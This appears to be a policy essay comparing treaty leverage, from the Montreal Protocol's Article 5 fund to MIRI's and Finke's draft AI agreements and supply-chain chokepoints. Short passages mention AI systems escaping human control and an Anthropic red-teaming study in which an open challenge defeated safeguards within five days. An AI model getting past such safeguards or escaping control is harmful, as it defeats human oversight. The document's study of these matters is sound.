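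India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs, but together they had about two billion people. If both had reached the protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. As non-members, they were not bound by that limit.

India and China said they would join the Montreal Protocol only if the industrialised states paid the extra cost of switching to other chemicals and helped them get the technology. The United States at first opposed a new fund, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It gave way shortly before the members met in London in June 1990. The members set up a three-year fund of $160 million and agreed to add $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

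Developing countries faced pressure from trade restrictions as well as the offer of money. The Protocol restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and in some products containing them. This would have hurt smaller developing countries that imported their refrigerators. India and China could make their own CFCs and had large home markets, so they could hold out for longer.

### How Article 5 works

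India wanted the treaty to say that developing countries' duties depended on receiving help. The members accepted a version of this in London, in Article 5 of the Protocol. It works as follows:

1. Paragraph 5 recognises that developing countries' ability to make the cuts, and their carrying them out, "will depend upon" the industrialised states effectively providing finance and technology.
2. Under paragraph 6, a developing country that has taken "all practicable steps" may notify the treaty's secretariat at any time that it cannot meet some or all of its duties because that help was inadequate.
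3. The secretariat passes the notice to all members. They must consider it at their next meeting and decide what to do.
4. Under paragraph 7, nobody may start non-compliance procedures against the country between its notice and that meeting. The members can prolong this protection.

The members try to decide by consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two thirds of all votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a decision on the other. In July 2026 members faced a possible vote over a seat on the committee that handles non-compliance. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, a vote would have been the first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's history.

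To be released under Article 5, a country that has not received its money must show that it tried to comply and that the lack of help caused its failure. If the members reject its explanation, or cannot agree to prolong the protection, the ordinary procedures become available again. Developing countries do not appear to have used the formal notice. They may not have needed it, since the industrialised states kept paying, or may have preferred to argue about money at the regular meetings.

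### Why this threat is easier to believe

A sunset clause puts the whole treaty at risk, while under Article 5 only the notifying country's own duties are in question.

| | Sunset clause | Article 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What may stop | The treaty, or a duty in it | One developing country's cuts |
| When | On a date set in advance | Whenever that country gives notice |
| What happens to other members' duties | They may end too | They continue |
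| If the members cannot agree | The treaty or duty lapses | The treaty continues, and protection from non-compliance procedures ends |

In the earlier test of leverage, a weaker party valued a treaty that the leaders ignored at 6 (N) and no treaty at 2 (L), so it would not really let the treaty lapse. Now let the party stop only its own cuts. It saves their cost, c, and suffers the harm that its own extra pollution does to it, e. Its position becomes

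N + c − e

If the cuts cost the party 3 and stopping them does it 1 in harm, stopping leaves it with 8, which is better than continuing unpaid, so its threat to stop is credible. Once the leaders pay, the party has 10 (P) and prefers to resume the cuts. This holds only while most other countries continue theirs. If every developing country stopped at once, the damage to the ozone layer would hurt all of them and leave each closer to where it would be without a treaty.

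The leaders should pay as long as the payment is smaller than the harm the extra pollution would do them. For CFCs, the payment was much smaller. American government studies in the late 1980s found that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer, mostly fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the cost of the cuts.

The same clause would have done little for most non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT. A country that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up almost nothing by promising not to build them. Suspending that promise would bring expense and danger, so c − e would be negative.

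### Thirty-six years of replenishments

The fund agreed in London became the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of converting factories and training technicians, and its executive committee has equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries. According to the Multilateral Fund, the treaty's members set its budget every three years, after a panel of experts has estimated what developing countries need. The budgets below are not adjusted for inflation and include sums carried over from earlier rounds.

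| Years | Budget ($ million) |
| --- | --- |
| 1991–1993 | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 476 |
| 2003–2005 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 508 |
| 2018–2020 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 695 |

The increase for 2024–2026 followed the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the treaty. HFCs replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Developing countries had taken on a new duty, and the members agreed on the largest budget in the fund's history just as that duty began to take effect.

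A replenishment gives developing countries a regular occasion to bargain without putting the treaty at risk. During the pandemic, the members did not settle the 2021–2023 budget until July 2022, halfway through the period. The fund ran on an interim budget until then, and the members' duties under the treaty continued.

The latest round fell well short of the estimated need. The experts estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members, who met in Kigali in November 2026, agreed on $695 million, little more than half the lower figure. The Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is carried over. New contributions are the lowest since the fund's first three years.

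The secretariat calls the sum adequate, but many delegates thought it did not reflect what countries need, EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports. The large carry-over partly supports the donors' position, because a fund with that much unspent money may not be able to use twice as much in the next three years. If conversions stall for lack of money, a developing country would have good grounds for a notice under paragraph 6.

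### What the money bought, and why it was enough

Members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) finds that almost all members have met their first targets under the newer HFC rules and that developing countries' HFC use began to fall in 2023. Compliance has been imperfect despite the payments. In the 2010s scientists traced a rise in emissions of one banned CFC largely to eastern China, and atmospheric measurements still show more HFC-23 than governments report.

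Only part of this was due to Article 5. The industrialised states wanted the ozone layer protected for their own sake, and had promised to cut their own CFCs before India and China asked for anything. The two countries' leverage produced the fund, but did not make the leading states stop using CFCs.

The bargain was much easier because chemical companies in the United States and Europe were already developing substitutes for CFCs, which they could hope to sell to every factory that switched. They were less willing to share the technology for making them. In the 1990s Indian manufacturers complained that patent holders refused to license a leading substitute or asked too much for it. The industrialised states could pay into a fund, but it was harder for them to make private firms share their technology.

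The sums were also small. The fund's new budget averages $232 million a year for nearly 150 developing countries. In 1988 the United States alone pledged the Philippines more than twice as much a year for the use of bases there. A demand that the leading states give up their military advantage or a large part of their industry would have met far more resistance, however well the clause was drafted.

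The 1992 UN climate convention adopted the same idea. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on finance and technology from rich countries. But the convention has no equivalent of the notice in paragraph 6, and without emission limits to suspend, developing countries had much less to bargain with.

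## What published AI agreements say about duration, review and exit

No treaty yet limits how capable AI may become, so a comparison of clauses has to rely mostly on researchers' drafts. The fullest come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, dates from September 2025. Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rewrote it as an agreement led by the United States and China. A conference version with the same title (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) followed in July 2026. It makes the same case but omits the agreement's articles, which appear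 in the full paper.

Finke outlines a shorter agreement that would come up for renewal after five years. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than limits on AI capability.

| | MIRI, September 2025 | MIRI, November 2025 | Finke, 2026 | Council of Europe, 2024 |
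| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | No end date |
| Review | All members meet every three years to review the treaty, and at least yearly for other business | The United States and China convene all members every three years | A new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits before the term ends | The parties meet when necessary |
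| Who decides on changes | All members; one negative vote blocks an amendment | The United States and China | The signatories, or a chosen subset of them | All parties must accept an amendment |
| Notice for withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months | 4 months | About 3 months |
| What a leaver must give up | Large clusters of AI chips, and advanced chipmaking equipment | The same | Nothing specified | Nothing |

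None of these texts gives weaker parties a majority vote on how long the treaty continues, which the NPT's members had in 1995. The MIRI drafts and the convention have no end date, so nobody votes on renewing them. Finke's agreement does need renewal, and its smaller signatories would take part in that decision, but each leading state could apparently refuse.

Members can still make a treaty with no end date ineffective. Finke points out that raising a limit on computing power far enough has the same effect as ending the agreement. Whoever sets the limit therefore holds much of the power that a renewal vote would give.

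### Who sets the limits in the MIRI drafts

Both MIRI drafts ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need oversight, and smaller ones do not. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times the limit.

The September draft would have created an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member had one vote. The members would have elected ten of the 15 seats on its executive council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have held the rest. MIRI reasoned that the NPT would probably have failed without those five states as central partners, but the draft did not give them a veto. A simple majority of the council could change the computing limits, so the 13 council members other than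 the United States and China could have tightened the limits on both.

*Article XIV* of MIRI's draft would let any member propose an amendment, but a third of the members would have to support considering it, and a single vote against it would defeat it. If the council had recommended the amendment, 90 days of silence would count as consent, but one rejection would still block it. MIRI wanted to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it, and cited the NPT's rigid amendment process as a model. MIRI's rule is stricter because it would give every member a veto, which the NPT gives only to the nuclear-weapon states and the members of the IAEA's board.

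A small state could therefore have stopped the others from repealing the ban, much as one permanent member of the Security Council can keep sanctions in force, but it could not have blocked a council majority from raising the numbers. A very large increase might have counted as a "fundamental" revision that needed an amendment, but the draft does not define the word.

The November version moved nearly all of these decisions to a new executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China.

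| Decision | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the computing limits | Majority of the 15-member council | Both the United States and China |
| Amend the articles | Every member, with no negative vote | Both the United States and China |
| Order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Both the United States and China |
| Allow a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, both on site |
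| Pay the regular budget | All members | Members of the council |

The two leading states could therefore raise the limits on themselves without anyone else's consent, and either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The council also decides by consensus whether a member has broken the agreement, and the draft does not exclude the accused state from that decision.

Members outside the council would keep several rights to speak:

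- They could recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt.
- They could raise a concern about any other member, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and respond within five days.
- They could request a short-notice inspection.
- They could attend the review conference every three years.

The November draft also gives other members less information to use on those occasions. Under the September draft, if the agency found that a declared training run violated the treaty, it had to give every member enough information to judge for itself. Under the November draft, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, and other members have no equivalent right. A review conference could therefore be discussing the two countries' compliance based mainly on what they chose to disclose.

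### Why two states, and who might join them

Scher and colleagues argue for concentrating authority because they think it reflects where power over AI already lies and makes the agreement more flexible, since fewer states have to approve a change.

The need for flexibility is real, because a fixed limit on computing weakens every year. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a run of C operations after t years would achieve what once required

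C × 3^t

After three years, the interval between review conferences, the same limit would allow a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing. After a little over four years the multiple would reach 100, the ratio between MIRI's two thresholds. A training run too small to need monitoring could then produce a model that the ban was meant to prevent.

Both drafts restrict research into better training methods to slow this trend. They also let the head of the technical staff change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, when waiting would create a security risk. Reviews every three years would be too slow for this.

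But speed is not a good reason to take away other members' votes. The September draft already let the council vote on a change to the limits if it had not reached consensus within 24 hours, so a body of 15 could have acted quickly enough. The argument from existing power is stronger, since the United States might refuse to sign a treaty that let a majority of other governments restrict its companies. MIRI had warned in September that prospective members might not trust a central agency with so much authority.

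Scher and colleagues expect that the council may admit other states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", though MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. The *Summary* also notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The Netherlands would therefore have a better claim to a seat than most countries. It would have to press that claim early, because MIRI's suggested path has the two leading states negotiate the limits first and other countries join afterwards.

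### Leaving the MIRI agreement

Both MIRI drafts copy the NPT's grounds for withdrawal, but they drop the duty to state the reasons and lengthen the notice from three months to twelve. The main departure from the NPT is what happens during that year:

1. The departing state gives notice to the agreement's technical body.
2. It removes from its territory every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, or permanently disables them. The council must approve whoever takes control of the chips.
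3. It does the same with its equipment for making advanced chips.
4. It cooperates with inspectors until they can certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI systems.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab might own. A state that left would therefore lose almost all of its serious AI computing. It could not easily replace what it lost, since the agreement denies non-members the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

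After leaving, the state could still face what the drafts call protective actions. A member with credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb facilities. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. Under the drafts, any unauthorised development above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, so a former member that repeated the training of DeepSeek-V3 could become a target. The other members promise not to retaliate for a measured protective action, and the council reviews it afterwards.

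Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in past treaties. They want barriers to exit because one state's departure could set off a race, and they cite North Korea's exit from the NPT as a warning. Removing the chips before a state leaves is also meant to make attacking that state unnecessary.

On paper, these terms would also bind a leading state. If the United States withdrew, it would have to dismantle or surrender its AI data centres while China, as the other member of the council, checked that it had done so. It is hard to imagine any American government doing this. The threat is much more believable for a country with a handful of data centres, because the United States and China could both enforce it. Under the November draft, the council can also amend the agreement without such a country's consent, and if the country objects, its only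 option is to withdraw and give up its chips.

Scher and colleagues list three stronger devices they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Or the leaders could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a leader withdrew. This would give some weaker parties physical control over something the leaders need, as the Philippines had with its bases. The licences could do the same if weaker parties were among the governments renewing them.

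### Does the MIRI agreement have an exit plan?

MIRI does not want the limits to last for ever, although it expects that they might be needed for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift them after several developments:

- Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a record of success lasting years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
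- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology.
- A single, globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

These suggestions appear in the explanation of the agreement, but none of its articles requires them, so the council could lift or keep the limits whether or not the suggestions are followed.

This gap led to an argument online after the November draft came out. Critics who favour a "controlled takeoff", in which governments keep developing AI slowly under supervision, objected that MIRI had no exit plan. They argued that the draft's restrictions would greatly slow the safety research that has to succeed before anyone can lift the limits. They also doubted that the agreement could last thirty years, since governments or companies might pull out at a bad moment. One critic said similar arrangements had often broken down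 in war games.

Defenders replied that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules once developers offer credible safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They thought anything more specific would be guesswork and that better-informed people should decide later. The critic answered that if this body began approving development, it would be carrying out the critics' own plan.

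The agreement has a procedure for lifting the limits, as its defenders say, but its critics are right that it has no plan for reaching that point. Neither answer helps weaker parties much, because the November text leaves the decision to the United States and China, which would have the most to gain commercially from resuming development.

MIRI had explained the omission in its first draft. It thought agreeing on how AI development should eventually continue was an "extra difficult step", and that governments could agree to stop the race without it. Leaving it out is a sensible way to get signatures, but weaker parties would sign before knowing what the leaders would owe them when development resumed, such as access to the new systems or a share of the profits. On withdrawal, a co-author said in the same discussion that they lacked particular expertise and did not have much confidence in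 the specific terms.

### Seven ways to relax an agreement

Finke starts by asking what should have to happen before governments relax the limits, a question MIRI put off. The paper assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computing used to train AI, and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. A great power that broke the agreement would then suffer mainly in reputation.

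Finke grades seven possible conditions against four criteria. *Accuracy* means the condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it artificially. *Verifiability* means all signatories can tell when it has been met. *Sovereignty* means a government can still get out of the agreement if its view of AI changes. *Precedent* means similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

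| Condition | What would relax or end the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only the consent of all parties | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | A set date, with a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | One state's decision to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | A period without serious harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
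| Global AI project | Governments set up a joint developer | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Enough safety research and social resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | Conditions that a new body writes during the agreement | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and the reasons for them are more useful than the grades themselves. A fixed date scores poorly on accuracy because it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Companies would also know in advance when to lobby governments. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could sabotage an incident count by deliberately causing an incident. If ending the limits depended on a global project that had to include a particular state, that state could keep them in place by refusing to join.

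Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy, and nobody yet knows how to write such a condition. Finke considers requiring mathematical proofs of safety, a full account of the concepts an AI model uses to produce its answers, or success in a test against misuse. The misuse test sounds the most practical, but its results can depend on who does the testing. Finke describes work by Sharma and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When an open challenge let anyone try, several people succeeded within five days.

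Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. None of these criteria covers whether states without advanced AI could hold the leaders to their promises. Under the sovereignty criterion, an easier exit is even an advantage, because Finke expects a government with no way out to be more likely to break the agreement or refuse to sign it. Koremenos explains fixed terms and withdrawal clauses in other treaties the same way. This reasoning is useful for getting the United States and China to join, but it treats the leaders' freedom to leave as something to protect.

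### Five years, and four months' notice

Finke combines several of these conditions in one recommendation. The signatories would accept the limits for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the signatories could not agree on the proposal in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

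Finke models the delay on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed to research before they knew what restrictions they needed. Because AI develops much faster than ozone disappears, Finke would apply the restrictions from the start and postpone only the decision on how to relax them.

Finke wants the signatories themselves to approve the conditions because some will be more worried about AI than others, and their disagreements should rule out conditions that are too lax or too strict. But the agreement is supposed to end after five years, and an extension seems to need everyone's consent, so the time limit favors states that want to resume development. A leading state could reject every strict condition and wait for the agreement to expire, while a cautious government that rejects weak conditions risks losing the limits altogether.

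On Finke's assumptions, NATO's smaller members would have a formal say in these decisions, but most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America would have one only if they also signed, which Finke expects the first signatories to press them to do. Even then, they could lose that say, because Finke suggests that if unanimity proves too difficult, the agreement could name a subset of signatories whose approval is enough to move to the next phase. The obvious members of that subset are the United States and China.

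Individual states could also leave earlier, on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins to build a data centre. The signatories should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction of a data centre using a gigawatt of power was 12 months, but the fastest completed facility for frontier AI had taken around four, and Finke chose the shorter time. In a sample of 86 international agreements that Koremenos had studied with a co-author, 28 percent had notice periods of about four months or less.

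The notice period therefore depends on how soon a departing state might need to be free of the agreement, and hardly at all on how much warning the other members need. Signatories to Finke's agreement would also keep their chips. A leading state that already owned enough data centres could spend the four months preparing and start a larger training run the day after it left. MIRI's draft would give the other members three times as much notice, and would at least require the leading state to dismantle its equipment first.

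Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty limited the warships of five powers and bound them until at least the end of 1936. Any one of them could end it for all five, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Under the same rule in an AI treaty, a leading state could not leave while the others stayed bound, but weaker parties would lose the treaty whenever one leading state chose to end it.

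### Earlier proposals and the Council of Europe convention

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty whose main provision was a global cap on the computing used to develop an AI system. It also called for negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap. MIRI's later drafts keep the idea of a cap and add much more detail on monitoring and exit.

In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a computing threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The plan's main review would cover individual AI projects and could happen at any time, which is probably more useful than a conference every few years. Its value to weaker parties would depend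 on whether their own institutes could vote on a pause, or only those of the countries where the developers are based.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention is open to non-European states, and the United States signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. China took no part in the drafting. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have done so.

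Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss how parties apply the convention, suggest amendments and help to settle disputes. It meets when the Council's secretary general considers it necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the committee of ministers asks. A majority can therefore call a meeting against the wishes of the most powerful party, which MIRI's November draft does not allow. Any party can leave without giving reasons, about three months after notifying the secretary general.

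These procedures would do little to restrain advanced AI. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It also sets no limit on computing power or other measurable cap for a conference to check.

### The UN dialogue and the Manchester Compact

The UN gives nearly all governments a place to discuss AI, but there are no treaty obligations for them to review. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reports each year on the risks and opportunities of AI. Both deal only with non-military uses.

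The dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs and cannot rule that a state has broken a promise. Its conclusions will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of 2024, during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Weaker states could use these meetings to agree on common demands before anyone drafts an AI treaty, which the non-aligned members of the NPT did not manage to do before the 1995 vote. The scientific panel could also give weaker states technical evidence that does not come from the leading states' agencies.

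Britain's proposal is narrower. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". Burnham wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

Independent checks and a duty to disclose incidents could give other governments better information about the leading states than the NPT's members get from national reports. So far these are only headings, without details, and Burnham's announced aims do not include an end date, a renewal vote or rules on leaving. The United States and China belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block terms it disliked. Most of the countries that would be weaker parties to an AI treaty have no seat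 of their own in the G20.

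## Whether these clauses would give leverage over the leading AI states

The table below compares the earlier cases by who most wanted the arrangement to continue, what the weaker side could withhold, and what would happen if the two sides failed to agree.

| Case | Who wanted it more | What the weaker side could withhold | If they failed to agree | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPT extension, 1995 | The nuclear-weapon states wanted permanence; most others also feared losing the treaty | Votes for permanence | Disputed, probably continuation | Permanence in return for mostly non-binding promises |
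| NPT reviews, 2000–2026 | Neither side, since the treaty was permanent | Consent to a document | The treaty continued | Two agreed documents, no disarmament schedule |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | United States | Its NPT membership and a halt to its plutonium programme | North Korea left | Fuel oil and a promise of two reactors |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2018–2025 | Iran and the European governments | Limits on enrichment | UN sanctions returned | Indirect talks, then sanctions |
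| Kyoto targets, 2012 | Developing countries | Very little, except for China and India | Targets lapsed | Several large emitters took no new target |
| New START, 2026 | Russia, by a little | Nothing, for states outside the treaty | It lapsed | No replacement |
| WTO digital duties, 2026 | United States | Consent to renewal | The ban lapsed | Small concessions at earlier renewals, none since the lapse |
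| USMCA, 2026 | Mexico and Canada | Little that the United States could not do without | It continues until 2036, with yearly reviews | No extension, despite Mexican concessions |
| Philippine bases, 1988 | United States | The bases | The agreement ran on to 1991 | $481 million a year |
| Philippine bases, 1991 | Both governments, the United States less than before | The bases | American forces left | No rent |
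| Ozone fund, from 1990 | Industrialised states | Membership, and later their own cuts | India and China stayed out | A fund that still pays |

North Korea, the Philippines in 1988, and India and China in 1990 got the most. Each controlled something the leading states could not obtain elsewhere. None needed other governments' votes, so the leading states could not defeat it by winning over a majority, as the United States did in 1995. Each could also bear the consequences of refusing.

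The leading states compensated these countries with money, fuel or equipment. No leading state gave up a main source of its military or economic strength in any of the cases. The 1996 test ban came closest, and the nuclear-weapon states had their own reasons for wanting it.

Of the countries that were paid, only the Philippines relied on an end date. North Korea used a notice of withdrawal, while India and China first refused to join and then obtained a conditional obligation. The ozone fund has lasted much longer than the other two bargains, probably because the money is renegotiated every three years while everyone's duties continue. Where the weaker side had nothing to withhold, as with Kyoto and New START, the end date just released the leading states from their obligations. We can't estimate a success rate from a handful of cases chosen for their clauses, but they suggest looking first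 at what other states could withhold from the leading AI states, and then at the clauses.

### What could other states withhold?

Most countries could not build frontier AI anyway, so their promise not to build it is worth little to the United States or China. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. South Korea is one of the strongest AI developers outside the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones.

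The promise to abstain would give other countries more leverage if the leaders really stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, and that if both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So by the first five-year vote, whether South Korea or France kept abstaining might matter a good deal. But these countries would have the least leverage over a leader that secretly kept developing AI, which is when they would need it most. Such a leader would have little to fear from countries that were years behind and falling further back.

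Some countries also supply things that the leading states need to build AI. The table draws on the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a MIRI essay on countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, and *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Input | Main suppliers outside the United States and China | Limit on its use as leverage |
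| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany | The light source comes from San Diego |
| Manufacture of AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwan relies on American protection |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | Micron, the third large supplier, is American |
| Ultra-pure materials | Japan | Japan also relies on American protection |
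| Packaging and testing | Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore, Mexico | Many countries do it, including China |

A government does not automatically control a company or factory on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds that companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production on Swiss soil accounts for only one. In Vietnam, domestic firms hold one position, while activity on its territory, some of it foreign-owned, accounts for four. Taiwan has both the company and most of the factories, but few governments recognise it as a state, so it could not easily join the treaty it might help to enforce.

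The best available test of this kind of leverage is the case of ASML. From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop the company selling some of its less advanced machines to China. The Dutch seemed to gain two concessions. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which an American official publicly called a "down payment", and ASML could keep shipping some machines to China until January 2024. But Dylan, who interviewed former senior officials from both governments about the talks, concludes that Washington would not have adopted its own controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking, and that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The Dutch also revoked licences early after the Americans noticed how many machines were going to China.

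The United States could have imposed its rules on ASML from the start, because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. One former official called this power a "pistol on the table". Officials held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

This was not quite a fair test, because the Dutch never threatened to cut off chipmakers that supply the United States, and former American officials have little reason to say that they feared a small ally. Still, such a threat would have been hard to believe, since stopping deliveries would have wrecked ASML's business and exposed the Netherlands to American pressure on finance or security.

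Dylan draws three conditions for real leverage from the case. The leading power must have no easy substitute for the asset, it must lose more from a cut-off than the supplier does, and the supplier must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. The second condition looks too strict. A leading state would compare its own likely loss from a cut-off with what it would give up by meeting the weaker party's demand. It might therefore concede something small, such as better reporting, even if the Dutch would lose more from a cut-off.

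Events in 2026 have not strengthened the Dutch position. In June the trade minister signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in the same week that the Netherlands was lobbying Washington against new restrictions on ASML (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Those restrictions are in the MATCH Act, which would force allies to follow American export rules. Congress may pass the bill this month as part of the annual defence bill (Reuters, 2026, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" on 2 December. If it passes, the Dutch government will have even less say over who can buy ASML's machines.

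### Sites, markets and customs officers

Land for data centres looks like the nearest equivalent of the Philippine bases, but American companies have plenty of sites at home. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's AI computing by 2031, and that all other countries except the United States and China will together have about 11 percent. A host government could seize or switch off the chips on its territory, but the leading states would lose only a small part of their capacity.

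Market access may be more useful as leverage, because many countries have a market and a government can restrict access gradually. Brookings notes that the wish to sell in Europe has changed how large American technology companies behave. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper on binding AI agents to international agreements, raises the possibility of middle powers admitting only AI agents that comply with certain standards. But restrictions would hurt the country's own users, and the United States might respond with tariffs, as it did when Canada retaliated over trade.

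The leading state can also withhold AI products that other states depend on. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Ordinary governments can also offer enforcement. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia. A treaty that tracked chips would need customs officers in such countries to stop shipments, and inspectors would need access to data centres in every country that had them. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, and suggests attracting them with technical help, shared costs and access to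 the coalition's computing. It also proposes trade restrictions and sanctions for those that refuse to join. A country like Malaysia could therefore ask for concessions when it joined, and would have more to offer in return than its promise not to build superintelligence.

### Could they act together?

The American technology industry depends on lithography machines, optics, wafers, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Together with Taiwan, these suppliers could do more to slow the leading states than a hundred other governments could by voting against renewal. They are also among the countries that rely most on American military protection.

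Brookings advises them not to use these supplies to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation they should avoid. Even a cautious joint effort to build their own AI capacity would probably provoke Washington, which could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage members. Brookings also finds the potential members divided. European governments compete over where to put data centres and whose company should lead, and France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica.

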